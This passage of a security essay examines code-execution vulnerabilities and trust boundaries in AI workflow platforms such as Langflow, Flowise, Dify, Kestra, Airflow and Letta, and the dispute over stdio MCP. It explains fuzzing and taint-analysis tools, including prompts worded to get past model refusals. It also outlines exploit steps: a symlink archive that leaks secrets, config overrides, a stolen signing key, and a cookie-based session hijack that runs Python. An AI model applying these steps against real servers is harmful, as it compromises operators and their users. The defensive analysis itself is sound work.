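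The better evidence is that the same weaknesses appear on platforms that share no code and use four programming languages between them. Kennedy therefore attributes the weaknesses to the assumption inherited from single-user tools rather than to isolated mistakes. The recurrence makes it unlikely that one careless team is responsible. But every platform on the list automates work, often with code that users write, so a search for code execution had a good chance of finding some.

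### Tracing data to dangerous calls

Researchers can also look for paths systematically. In taint analysis, a tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports any that reaches a sink without passing an effective check. Taint analysis applies Denning's idea of information flow to source code. A static tool analyzes the code without running it, while a fuzzer runs the program many times with different inputs and monitors its behavior.

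*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, an early static analysis tool for AI software. LLMSmith searched 11 frameworks for chains of calls leading from a function meant for app developers to one that executes code. It extracted 51 chains in about 20 seconds, which led the team to 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of them allowing remote code execution. The team then tested 51 apps that might be affected and successfully attacked 17.

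A chain of calls shows only that one function can lead to another, and the user's text may never get that far. AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe, settles the question by running the application. (The two teams are different, despite the shared surname.) It finds the sinks in the code and traces their callers backwards. A language model reads the names of the functions along the way and writes a prompt that should bring them into use. For a function called "calculator", it might ask the application to work out a sum. AgentFuzz sends the prompt, records which functions ran, and gives the prompt a score:

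F = αS + βD − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the ones that lead to the sink. D measures how close the program came to the sink and equals x⁻ᵏ, where x is the length of the shortest route to the sink from any function that ran. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same prompt or call chain, which keeps it from getting stuck on one. AgentFuzz rewrites the highest-scoring prompt and tries again, for up to five minutes per sink. It may change what the prompt asks for, or insert text, such as a required keyword, that satisfies a condition in the code.

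With the published weights (α = β = 0.5 and k = 1), S can add up to 5 to the score, while D adds at most 0.5 when the sink is one or more steps away. The meaning of the prompt therefore affects the score much more than distance does. Without S, AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities instead of 34.

Those 34 came from 828 sinks in 20 open-source applications. Three were in Langflow and none in Dify. The developers exploited all 34, although 14 required wording that got past the model's refusals or the application's instructions to it. Telling a model to reject dangerous requests is evidently weak protection. On the same applications, only 10 of LLMSmith's 342 reports were real vulnerabilities. Its false-positive rate in its own paper was 13.7 percent, but that was for call chains in frameworks, an easier test than exploiting finished applications.

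The AgentFuzz paper reports that the tool finds 97 percent of real vulnerabilities, a measure called recall. That figure is probably too high, because the list of real vulnerabilities came mostly from AgentFuzz itself. The developers also checked 83 randomly chosen sinks that the tool had passed as safe and found one vulnerable. If that rate held for all the sinks it had passed, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities and its recall would be nearer 80 percent. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true figure could be well above or below that. In the missed case, the application stored the attacker's text during one exchange and ran it during the next.

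*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) starts tracing at the model's output instead of the user's input. Its static tool recognises 97 programming interfaces to language models and 236 sinks. It uses a model to discard paths where users can't influence the prompt or where the program checks the output properly. Of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. AgentFuzz found so few largely because it has to run each application and often could not get it working. Each team's tool came first in that team's own comparison, so neither ranking shows which is best.

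TaintP2X also comes closest to measuring how common these paths are. It reported 101 paths in 75 of the 4,772 public code repositories it scanned, or about 1.6 percent. Developers had confirmed only seven of the vulnerabilities by publication, and the tool missed almost a quarter of the known cases in its own test, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The figure covers only paths that start from a model's output.

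Data may also pass through several tools on its way to a sink. An agent might search the web for a patch, download it, save it as a file and run the file. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such sequences by linking two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one saves something that the other can later read. It reports 365 vulnerabilities in 20 applications, including Langflow, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Of the 365, 200 ended in commands or code, and 140 involved harmful text from outside data, such as a web page, instead of the user's own message. The totals may include some intended behaviour, because the test for commands checked only whether the attacker's text had influenced what the agent ran. An agent designed to download and run scripts could therefore count as vulnerable.

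These tools would probably all have missed the database options in Flowise. They test what happens to prompts and model output, whereas an editor types those options into a settings form. Most also depend on a prewritten list of sinks. LLMSmith's list had only three functions, which explains 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities it missed in the AgentFuzz comparison. ChainFuzzer's longer list covers Python functions for running code and commands, fetching web pages, rendering templates and querying databases, but not for opening a database connection.

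A language model that reads the code can look for dangers that nobody has listed. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the security vendor Knostic that uses a model this way. The tool first discards all functions that outside input can't reach, which in the encryption library OpenSSL cut 15,232 functions to 390. A model then narrowed those to 49 that looked exposed. For each remaining function, the model considers what the code does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong. It then reasons through a possible attack and builds a temporary container to test whether the attack works. The tool found previously unknown flaws in widely used projects, and the projects tested included Flowise.

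Jahnke and colleagues had less success when they ran Claude's publicly available security review on Flowise. The only remote code execution flaw it reported was an outdated sandbox library, but it helped them find variants of flaws they had already discovered. Both results depend on the models available at the time (OpenAnt used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), so newer models may well do better.

OpenAnt also assumes the attacker has no administrator account. This reduces false alarms, but a tool with that assumption may dismiss a path that only administrators can use. A defender should keep such a path on the list, because an administrator might import a stranger's file.

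## What makes an input lower-trust, and when a feature becomes a vulnerability

Whether a code-execution path is a vulnerability depends on who is allowed to run code, so a list of paths isn't enough to identify the vulnerabilities. Dify's Code node is meant to let editors run code, so an editor who does so is using the product normally. On a platform that reserves code for administrators, an editor who ran the same code through a database setting would be bypassing that restriction.

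An input is lower-trust relative to the role meant to use a path, so the same editor can be lower-trust for an administrators-only form and fully trusted for the Code node. For paths that run without a sandbox, a rough test is whether operators would give the person a terminal on the server, since being able to run commands there is much like having one. Most would say yes for an administrator and no for a customer. If they hesitate over the flow editors, nobody has yet decided whether those editors should have that much access.

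The test applies to files and data through the people who wrote them. A file deserves no more trust than the least trusted person who could have changed it, unless someone able to judge its contents has checked it since. The kettle manual is only as trustworthy as the supplier. Customers typed the delivery notes in the order database, so those notes deserve only as much trust as the customers, even though the database belongs to the shop. A flow template in a shared folder deserves only as much trust as the people who can overwrite it, and a language model's reply only as much as the people who wrote any part of its prompt.

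### Airflow's written trust model

Telling a feature from a vulnerability is much easier when the developers have written down whom they expect to run code. Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model* does this for each type of user. Airflow jobs are called Dags (from "directed acyclic graph"), and each is defined in a Python file that sets out its tasks and their order. Processes called workers carry out the tasks.

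| User type | Trusted with running code? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment manager | Yes | Installs and configures the whole system |
| Dag author | Yes | Writes the Python that the workers run |
| Admin | Indirectly | Can configure connections |
| Operations user | Indirectly | Has nearly the same access as an admin |
| Connection configuration user | Indirectly | Can set unsafe connection options |
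| Regular user | No | Works with existing Dags in the web interface |
| Viewer | No | Can only read |

Users can also gain code execution indirectly. In Apache Airflow, a connection stores the address, credentials and options for a database or another service. Some of the add-on packages that handle connections accept options so unsafe that the next Dag to use the connection may run code chosen by the user who configured it. Jahnke's team found a similar route to code execution in Flowise's database settings, and Flowise patched it as a vulnerability. Airflow instead tells deployers that people who configure connections "should be highly trusted".

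A vendor could dismiss any flaw by declaring the affected role trusted, but the declaration is still useful because it tells deployers which roles are trusted, which they would otherwise have to guess. It protects only deployers who read it and assign the role accordingly, and the name "connection configuration user" doesn't suggest a person who can run code.

Under the model, trust in one person can also differ between parts of a system. Dag authors may run any code on the workers, in the process that reads Dag files, and in the process that waits for events. They may not add code to the scheduler or the API server, which should load code only from installed packages or from a plugins folder that authors can't write to. A Dag file is therefore a fully trusted input to a worker but a lower-trust input to the scheduler.

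A deployment choice can remove this distinction. The Local Executor, one of Airflow's options for running tasks, runs them on the scheduler's own machine, where an author's code could interfere with the scheduler and change Airflow's configuration. Apache Airflow says that deployers who choose this option must trust their authors not to do so. The authors have the same permissions as before, but granting those permissions requires more trust.

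Dag authors also have to trust each other. Apache Airflow has an experimental feature that separates teams in the web interface, but the project advises deployers to assume that every author can still access every Dag and all shared resources. If a company wouldn't let its marketing analysts access the payroll jobs, a marketing Dag is a lower-trust input to payroll, and the two teams probably need separate installations.

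Airflow's security model also makes authors responsible for the safety of their code, because Airflow doesn't check or sandbox it. In particular, authors must not pass values that users type into the web interface to other code without sanitizing them first.

### A value supplied when a job starts

CVE-2026-30898 concerns authors who failed in that duty because Airflow's own documentation misled them. Airflow's BashOperator is a ready-made task that runs a shell command. The author writes the command as a template, and Airflow fills in the values when the job runs. Some of those values can come from `dag_run.conf`, which holds whatever a user supplied when starting the job.

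Suppose an author writes an Airflow Dag that prepares a sales report, and whoever starts it types in a region. If the author has put that value straight into a shell command, Airflow fills it in before the shell parses the command. The shell then parses the typed text the same way as the author's, so the person who starts the job can add a command of their own.

The operators trust the author to run code on the worker, but not the person who starts the job, so the region is a lower-trust input. It influences what runs, and no boundary prevents that. Any installation with a Dag like this is vulnerable unless only authors can start the job.

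It is harder to decide whose vulnerability this is. Under Airflow's written model, the fault is the author's. But Kennedy found that the beginner's guide taught the pattern without a warning, so an author who followed the guide had good reason to think the pattern was safe.

Vats (2026), in *CVE-2026-30898*, announced the flaw for Apache on 17 April, attributing it to a bad example in the documentation and asking users to check whether their own Dags follow it. Apache's low rating probably applies to the example, which does no harm by itself. Kennedy's 8.8, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30898* (2026) also lists, probably applies to an installation that copied the example, which may let any user who can start a job take over a worker.

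Airflow 3.2.0 corrected the documentation but did not change the BashOperator, so upgrading does not fix a Dag that someone has already written, and defenders have to read their Dags to find the dangerous ones. Upgrading may even mislead them, because a scanner that goes by version numbers will pass an upgraded installation that still has the dangerous Dag, and will flag an older one whose authors never copied the documentation's example.

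A second identifier followed on 1 June for the same pattern and the same documentation correction. OSV's *CVE-2026-42252* (2026) lists the installations most likely to be exposed as Airflow deployments shared by several teams and hosted services that let customers start jobs. Its score of 9.1 is based on the attacker needing no account, although its description has a logged-in user starting the job. If an ordinary account is required, the CVSS formula gives 8.1. This kind of mistake keeps recurring, as the entry also mentions two similar documentation corrections under 2025 identifiers.

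There is a reasonable case for changing only the documentation. The BashOperator is meant to run shell commands, and workflow authors have good reasons to fill in parts of them, such as a date that Airflow supplies. Airflow can't determine from the template alone whether a value is meant to be data or part of the command. Still, Airflow relies on workflow authors' judgement, and some of them may have been learning the wrong lesson from its beginner's guide for years.

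### Kestra's webhook

Kestra has a similar problem in which the person who starts the job needs no account. Kennedy reported that a flow could pass data from a web request into a shell command on the Kestra host. Kestra's maintainer answered that only trusted users have permission to create and execute workflows, and closed the report as intended behaviour.

That is true of creating workflows, but an author can give a flow a webhook, a web address that another program calls to start it. Kestra's *Harden your deployment with isolation and network controls* confirms that these addresses work without a login even when the deployer has turned logins on. The caller needs only the key in the address and can then choose the data that the flow receives. The maintainer's answer therefore covers the trusted author who writes the flow, but not the outsider who supplies its data.

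Kennedy calls these webhooks unauthenticated, which is slightly too strong. The caller must hold a valid key, so the path is post-authentication in the terms used here. Kestra's *Trigger Webhook* also describes the address as authenticated, but adds that the key is its only protection. Keys in web addresses tend to end up in the logs of proxies and load balancers, where more people can read them than intended.

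Suppose the key never leaks and only GitHub has it. GitHub calls the webhook whenever someone opens an issue on a public project, and passes on the issue's title. Although GitHub is a trustworthy caller, a stranger wrote the title. Since version 2.0.10, Kestra can also verify a signature on each request, which proves that the request came from someone who knows a shared secret and that nobody altered it on the way. GitHub's request would pass this check, but the title would still be a lower-trust input.

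By late November 2026, Kestra's documentation page *Trigger Flows from External Apps via Secure Webhook URLs* told authors to treat everything the caller sends as untrusted. It explained that Kestra fills in a script's template before the script runs, so a value placed there becomes part of the code. Authors should instead put the value in an environment variable, which the script reads as data. As in Airflow, the platform runs whatever it receives, and the author must keep outsiders' text out of the code.

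Kestra does fix other flaws that involve outside data. *CVE-2026-48129* in the US National Vulnerability Database concerns flows that used data from a webhook to name a file. A caller could choose a name that made Kestra write the file outside the task's working folder, and Kestra released fixes for four release lines. Here too, the flow's author had passed along untrusted data. The two decisions may be consistent, because an author can reasonably expect a task's files to stay in its folder but can't expect a shell to ignore part of a command.

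Kestra also guards against people writing flows without permission. In some versions of the open-source edition, an attacker could bypass the login by requesting a URL with a particular ending, then create and run flows as root inside the worker's container. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49869* rates this 10.0, the maximum score, and Kestra fixed it. Kestra authors run scripts every day, so the vulnerability was that someone who wasn't an author could run them too.

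### The airtight hatchway

Vendors who close such reports are relying, knowingly or not, on an old argument. Raymond Chen, who blogs at Microsoft, has for years collected reports of supposed vulnerabilities that require the attacker to already have the power the attack is supposed to provide. He files them under a line from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about a plan that "rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway". *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025) sums up the idea as a requirement that a vulnerability get someone from the outside of the hatchway to the inside.

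In Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013), Chen discusses a report that a file with a certain name in a certain directory could force the machine to restart. The report was correct, but only administrators could write to that directory. In a Microsoft post of the same title from July 2026, the supposed attacker disables security features by changing settings that only administrators can change. Chen compares this to calling a lock insecure because someone inside the room can open the door. He adds that if there is a flaw, it lies in whatever was supposed to keep people away from those settings.

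The argument is sound, and it rules out many vulnerability reports about AI platforms. If operators already let someone write Python on the server, that person gains nothing by finding a way to run Python through a template. For the same reason, a developer's own tool configuration on her own laptop is not a vulnerability. The argument may also explain Kestra's reply to Kennedy's other finding, about the setting that selects a script's interpreter, since an author who can already write the script gains little from choosing the program that runs it.

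But the argument fails when applied to the wrong person. In the Flowise import attack, the employee who clicks is already inside the hatchway, because Flowise lets her configure tool servers. A vendor who asks whether she could have run the command anyway will conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the import lets in the stranger who wrote the file. The vendor must ask about whoever chose the input, even if somebody else carried out the last step. With a Kestra webhook, that person may be two steps away, behind both the flow's author and the service that makes the call.

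This point probably explains why Dify closed Kennedy's report as working as designed. Dify's sandbox accepts preliminary code, called the preload, and runs it as root before the sandbox's restrictions take effect. Kennedy describes the preload as supplied by the server, and if only Dify's own server can supply it, whoever controls the preload already has inside access. But only a key protects the sandbox. If a deployer keeps the default key, any program that knows it and can reach the sandbox over the network could presumably send its own preload, which would give an outsider a way in. Kennedy advises deployers to turn the preload off and replace the default key.

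Dify has treated related problems as flaws before. According to vArmor's *harden the AI application development platform*, documentation for a tool that restricts containers, Dify fixed an escape through the same preload field in October 2024. NVD's *CVE-2025-3466* describes another case, in which code written in the Code node could replace built-in functions before the restrictions applied and then run as root. A Code node user is clearly on the lower-trust side of the boundary, because the sandbox exists to contain that user's code.

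### OX Security against stdio MCP

The broadest challenge to the "by design" defence is *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which the security vendor OX Security published in April 2026. OX called stdio MCP a critical, systemic vulnerability. It argued that the flaw was in the official MCP development kits from Anthropic, MCP's creator, and that every product built on them inherited it.

OX Security's technical companion piece explains that the kit starts whatever command an application passes to it, and that nothing warns a developer who lets users fill in the command. OX proposed to Anthropic that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or that the kit refuse arbitrary commands until the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name.

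To support its case, OX cited more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count is weak evidence because it includes copies on the laptops of developers who write their own configuration. OX's researchers also ran commands on six production platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to projects and vendors, which is stronger evidence. OX's table of affected products has ten entries, three of them listed as patched.

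Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as saying this isn't a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, which makes a widely used library for AI applications, also called the behaviour expected. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reports a similar reply from Microsoft. It says all three companies reason that a general standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run, so application developers must check their inputs and users must decide which projects to trust.

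Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to place responsibility on developers. On its security page, the Model Context Protocol project argues that a malicious tool server gains no new access by running code, because it could already do so once the client started it.

Anthropic's quoted statement fits only part of OX's evidence. It describes a coding assistant that proposes a change to a configuration file on the user's own machine and waits for the user to agree. On Flowise or LiteLLM, the person who supplied the command didn't own the machine, and the owner never had a chance to refuse. The point about developers' responsibility does cover these platforms, and another of Chen's examples supports it.

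Chen's 2010 Microsoft post with the hatchway title describes a report that blamed a Windows function because some application might pass it untrusted data. The function runs at the same security level as the application, so it gives an attacker no additional access. The MCP kit likewise receives a command from the application and can't determine whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Flowise could have determined this, or at least prompted the importer about it.

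This is a good reason to place the vulnerability in Flowise rather than MCP, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to leave the kit unchanged. Chen's colleagues promised to fix the file that forced a restart, even though they didn't consider it a vulnerability. An "unsafe" option might have alerted developers who hadn't realised what they were exposing. It would have done little for Flowise, whose developers knew the risk and wanted the feature anyway. A fixed list of commands would protect users better, but it would restrict general-purpose applications, whose users expect to add tools that the developer has never heard of.

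### Obsidian's rule in four settings

Obsidian Security takes a position between OX and Anthropic. It doesn't regard stdio MCP as a vulnerability in itself. Its rule of thumb is that stdio MCP becomes one when there is no boundary to stop a less trusted source from influencing what a more trusted environment starts. Whether that is the case depends on the setting, and Obsidian works through four settings.

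**Local tools.** On a developer's own machine, the client, the tool server and the user all have the same level of trust, so Obsidian treats running the server in a container as optional extra protection. The tool's code usually comes from a stranger through a public package registry. Obsidian considers this the ordinary risk of installing software and advises the same caution as for any other install. That seems like the right way to assign blame, though a careful user would still want to know who publishes the package.

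**Coding agents.** A coding agent's language model can edit files on the user's machine, perhaps including the file that lists tool servers, and a prompt injection in a web page or document may influence those edits. OX counts five such products as vulnerable: Windsurf, Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Obsidian counts only Windsurf, and reports that it was also the only one whose vendor acknowledged and fixed the problem. Both agree that Windsurf was the only one of the five where the attack needed no user action, but they disagree about whether the user's approval in the other four counts as a boundary.

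**Hosted single-user applications**, such as GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz, run as web services but expect only one user. Many have no login. Their maintainers regarded command execution as normal for a local tool and didn't patch it, even after the flaws received CVE identifiers. Obsidian calls this setting "more debatable" and leaves most of the work of securing the program to the person who installs it. Anyone who makes such a program reachable from other machines should add access controls, isolate it and keep it off the public internet.

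While only the owner can reach the program, no lower-trust person is using it, although a file from a stranger would still count as a lower-trust input. Once the program is on the internet with no login, anyone who finds it can choose a command for it to run. That is fairly clearly a problem, though it is debatable whether the developer who shipped the program that way or the owner who exposed it should fix the problem.

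Obsidian's concern is strongest for services such as Flowise, Langflow and LiteLLM, where people with different levels of trust share a server. An ordinary user who can configure a stdio tool server there can access what belongs to other users. Asking that user to approve the command doesn't help, because she is the person the boundary is meant to restrict. Someone the operators trust to run code has to approve it.

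An installation can move from one setting to another without any change to its code. OX describes Langflow as designed for local deployment, but used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 915 copies open to the internet. Because Langflow logged visitors in automatically at the time, anyone who reached one of these servers could obtain a session and configure a tool server. Automatic login is convenient on a laptop but a serious mistake on a public server, and the program can't reliably detect which it is running on. This is a reason for safe defaults even in software that its developers consider a personal tool.

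### Where the sides still disagree

The sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree mainly over who has to act. Nobody disputes that a stranger who can write the command in a tool server's configuration can run code, and Kestra's documentation now describes its webhook problem about as plainly as Kennedy does.

Kennedy accepts most of the vendors' argument that securing an installation is the operator's job, but says it fails when the necessary defences don't exist or when anyone on the internet can start the code. That objection is fair to a platform with no usable sandbox, but less fair to Kestra, which can run tasks in separate Docker or Kubernetes containers and recommends doing so for flows with webhooks. Nobody in the dispute offers figures on whether enough operators will read that recommendation.

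Kennedy also tells operators to treat permission to start a workflow as equivalent to its author's permission to run code. Airflow's model and Kestra's documentation both imply that starting a job is harmless as long as the author has handled the input values properly. That is true of a well-written flow, but Kennedy's rule is safer for an operator with two hundred flows they haven't read. The operator can relax the rule for each flow once someone has checked it.

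There is also no agreement on when a personal tool becomes shared infrastructure. Obsidian finds it understandable that young projects put adoption before security, and says that expectations change once organisations depend on them. It doesn't say who should notice the change. OX would avoid the question by making the development kits strict from the start, but this would also restrict the many developers who only run their own commands.

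The outcome of these arguments matters to defenders because it determines which problems receive a CVE identifier and a patch. Kennedy's findings in Kestra and Dify have neither, because the vendors consider the behaviour intended. A defender who worked only from published vulnerabilities would leave Kestra's webhook out of the threat model, even if one of the defender's own flows passed a stranger's text to a shell.

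## How an input comes to influence configuration

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle wants to run her own program on the shop's server. She has no account and can only send messages and perhaps upload a document. She could send configuration along with her message, if the server accepts it. She could get an administrator's password or session and write the configuration herself. Or she could word her complaint so that the chatbot's language model produces a command or code, which the platform then runs. Researchers have made all three approaches work on real products.

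### Inputs that carry configuration

Someone who imports a stranger's flow file at least has a chance of seeing the danger, because the file consists of configuration. Configuration is harder to notice in a request that seems to be for something else or that the interface doesn't offer.

Letta is a platform for building AI agents that remember earlier conversations. Its web interface let logged-in users add MCP tool servers using either of two connection types, both over the web. OX Security read the source code and found that Letta's server also accepted a third type, stdio. The researchers pressed the "Test connection" button, intercepted their own request and changed the connection type to stdio. Letta's production servers then ran the command the researchers had put in the request.

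Users can edit any request that leaves their own machine, whatever options the browser menu shows, so Letta's server needed to reject stdio itself. A defender who turns off a feature and sees it disappear from the interface should also check that the server refuses requests to use it.

Langflow had a similar gap, CVE-2026-48519, in its public chatbots, which need no login. Lahav found that when a visitor sent a message, the browser sent a request of about 50 kilobytes containing the whole flow, including every node, every connection and every component's Python code. Langflow built the flow from this copy, so a visitor could change the code before sending it and Langflow would run the changed version.

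Another researcher's account, published by HackerNoon, explains how the problem arose. Langflow has one route (an address that accepts a particular kind of request) for editors building a flow and another for visitors to a public chatbot. The editors' route requires a login and has an optional field for a complete flow definition, which lets editors test changes without saving them. If the field is empty, Langflow loads the saved flow from its database. The public route had the same field and passed its contents to the same code. Editors are already allowed to write components, but on the public route the field let anyone run code.

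Langflow ran the visitor's code while it was still assembling the flow, so the flow didn't have to work. An attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which is part of any shared link. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) recommends removing the field from the public route, so that visitors can run only the flow that its owner saved. Requiring a login would also have fixed the vulnerability, but chatbots could no longer have been public.

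### One flaw with two numbers

The flaw that the OSV entry and the HackerNoon account describe as CVE-2026-33017 is almost certainly the one Lahav found. The vendor's advisory on CVE-2026-48519, which vuln.today's *Langflow CVE-2026-48519* (2026) reproduces, gives the same route and field, and the code runs at the same stage of building the flow. Lahav reported the problem on 8 February 2026 and the other researcher on 25 February. The two accounts date the repair to 13 March and 10 March.

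The main evidence against this is that the records give different versions for Langflow's fix. Langflow fixed CVE-2026-33017 in version 1.9.0, but NVD's *CVE-2026-48519 Detail* lists every version before 1.9.2 as affected. An incomplete first repair could explain the difference, but neither record mentions one. Either way, version 1.9.2 fixes both CVEs.

An earlier disagreement about versions was more dangerous. Langflow announced in its release notes that version 1.8.2 fixed the flaw, and public vulnerability databases repeated this. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tried the published attack on 1.8.2 and found it still worked in both the Python package and the official Docker image. No fixed release existed at the time, and attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Engelberg and Ouzan work for JFrog, a security vendor, but anyone with a copy of 1.8.2 could repeat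 their test.

### Overrides that a platform accepts on purpose

Neither Letta nor Langflow seems to have intended outsiders to send such settings. But some platforms deliberately let callers change a flow's settings for a single run. A shop could use this to request shorter answers on mobile phones without maintaining a second flow.

In Flowise, such a request contains an object called `overrideConfig`. The *Prediction* page of Flowise's documentation gives examples that change the maximum length of the model's answers or replace its system prompt. If the request doesn't name a particular node, the change applies to every node of the same type.

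Flowise originally accepted these overrides by default. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-5cph-wvm9-45gj* (November 2024) acknowledges that the feature is intentional but says it should be off by default and have strong protections. According to the advisory, a caller could use it to run code in a sandbox, escape from that sandbox and extract the server's variables, among other things. The advisory's CVSS score of 7.2 assumes an attacker with high privileges, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the attacks also work through a website's chat window. If the attacker needs no privileges, the score is 9.8.

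Flowise turned the feature off by default in version 2.1.4. According to its *v2.1.4 Migration Guide*, users who want it must switch it on and select each setting that a request may change.

The new switch protected the settings of nodes, but two other parts of the program used the same object without checking it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69258* (2026) disclosed this flaw on 4 August, a few days after Flowise development had stopped. Both parts added the caller's values last to the record of the current conversation, so those values replaced the genuine ones, just as an editor's settings replaced the safe file path in the SQLite Record Manager. A visitor who knew another customer's conversation identifier could have read or added to that conversation.

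The visitor could also set variables that the flow's nodes refer to. Flowise's full advisory warns that an editor may have used such a variable in a web address, a database query or a file path, which the visitor would then control. Whether the flaw lets an outsider influence configuration therefore depends on the flow. If the shop's chatbot uses the variable only to greet people, a false value produces a wrong greeting.

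Langflow calls its overrides tweaks. According to Langflow's *Restrict API tweaks*, written for version 1.12, callers can by default change almost any field in a flow. Code fields and some other privileged settings stay blocked, so a tweak can't directly replace a component's Python. This protection depends on the developers recognising every dangerous field, and the Flowise database options show that a harmless-looking field can lead to running code.

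By default, the "API" button next to each field in the editor only adds that field to the sample code that Langflow generates for programmers. It can be mistaken for a permission setting, but the server accepts tweaks to unmarked fields as well. Deployers can limit tweaks to marked fields by setting the policy to `declared`. However, if a flow has no marked fields, Langflow treats the policy as permissive, so an editor can't block tweaks by leaving every field unmarked. Under the `off` policy, the server refuses all tweaks, but callers can still send a chat message and a session identifier, which is all the shop's chatbot needs.

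Callers of this interface normally need an API key, but that may not keep the public out. Langflow's instructions for adding a chat window to a website recommend including a key in the page. They also advise storing the key securely and filling it in from an environment variable, but the visitor's browser still needs the key to send messages, so the visitor can find it there. Every path that needs only a key would then be open to anyone who visits the shop's website. If an administrator made the key, it carries an administrator's privileges, so a visitor would not need tweaks to change the configuration.

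### Inputs that gain the right to configure

An attacker who can't send configuration directly may still be able to gain the access to do so, most easily by signing up for an account. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes Bisheng, an AI application platform that let registered users configure a stdio tool server. This path required authentication, but anyone could register.

CVE-2026-7524 in Langflow required more steps. It affected flows that let people upload documents and then ask a chatbot about them. Langflow accepted archives, which are single files that contain many documents, and some archives can include symbolic links. A symbolic link looks like a file but points to another file somewhere else. Lahav describes an attack that works as follows:

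1. An outsider uploads an archive. One entry has the name of an ordinary document but is a link to a file on the server.
2. Langflow unpacks the archive and opens each document to extract its text. When it opens the link, it reads the server's own file.
3. The text goes into the vector database along with the genuine documents.
4. The outsider asks the chatbot about it. The platform retrieves the passage, and the model repeats it in its answer.
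5. If the file contained the superuser's password, the outsider logs in and runs code with the features that Langflow provides for this purpose.

Langflow can receive the superuser's password in an environment variable, and Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. In a container, the link only has to point to the first process's file.

The archive is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The outsider has no permission to read the server's files, but Langflow does, and it used that permission to open whatever the link pointed to. The fix is simple because a collection of documents doesn't need links. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-378* (2026), version 1.9.2 refuses them when it unpacks an archive. The entry lists six affected components, so a defender who searched only for the basic "Read File" node would have missed the other five.

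The flaw also threatened deployers who don't put the password in an environment variable. *Security Bulletin* (2026), published by Langflow's owner, IBM, describes an attack that uses the archive to read Langflow's secret signing key. When a user logs in, Langflow issues a token that identifies the user and signs it with this key. For later requests, Langflow checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge an administrator's token that Langflow will accept.

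### The same key through a profile picture

Another flaw exposed the signing key without any upload or chatbot. Langflow shows profile pictures on its login page, so the route that serves them can't require a login. Before version 1.7.1, Langflow took a folder name and a file name from the request, added them to the picture folder's path and returned whatever file was there. It didn't check that the file was still inside the picture folder, so a single request could fetch the key.

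This is CVE-2026-33497, and attackers have looked for it. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports 457 signals of matching requests between 19 and 30 August 2026. They peaked on 28 August, with 127 signals from 72 sources, and fell to 17 signals two days later. From 19 to 31 August, CrowdSec saw 275 different IP addresses.

CrowdSec can't confirm that any of these attempts succeeded. There were probably far fewer than 275 attackers, since one person can rent many machines. Of the 251 addresses that CrowdSec examined more closely, 157 were in a single Amazon region in Dublin. The counts come only from machines in CrowdSec's network, so they don't show how many Langflow servers received such requests. CrowdSec, which sells security products, says the advisory came out five months before the first attempt. But its detection rule for this flaw only went live on 3 August, so earlier attempts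 could have gone unnoticed.

CrowdSec thinks the short burst may have been someone collecting keys for later use. If so, upgrading isn't enough, because a stolen key keeps working until the deployer replaces it.

The National Vulnerability Database scores this flaw 7.5, the CVSS score for a flaw that lets an attacker without an account read everything but change nothing. That is accurate for the request itself, but a threat model also has to cover what the attacker can do with the file. On a platform where administrators may run code, the administrator's password and the signing key are in effect permissions to run code, so anything that can expose them deserves the same attention as a code editor.

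### A web page that borrows a session

An attacker may not need to steal a secret from the server if someone else's browser is already logged in. This was the problem in CVE-2025-34291, which Obsidian Security reported to Langflow in July 2025, ten months before stating its principle.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading what another site returns. A server can relax this rule for sites it works with, but Langflow had relaxed it for every site, even for requests sent with a user's cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser stores for a site and sends back with later requests. By itself this did little harm, because the browser withheld Langflow's main login cookie from requests made by other sites. But Langflow also had a refresh cookie, which a browser uses to get new login tokens when the old ones expire. This cookie lasted up to a week, and browsers sent it with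 requests from any site.

The attack required a logged-in Langflow user to open a hostile web page. A script on the page requested new tokens from Langflow, the browser attached the refresh cookie, and Langflow allowed the script to read the reply. The script then used the new token to send Python code to a route that checks the code of custom components. Checking a function's definition in Python can run parts of it, so this route ran the attacker's code.

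The history of that route shows why a login doesn't remove a path from the threat model. In July 2023, a GitHub user pointed out that the route let anyone run code without logging in. A contributor proposed a fix in November 2024, but it would have broken existing features and was not adopted. In March 2025, Langflow put the route behind a login, which is the official fix for CVE-2025-3248. The route remained available to anyone with a valid session, and four months later Obsidian reported that any web page could use a logged-in user's session.

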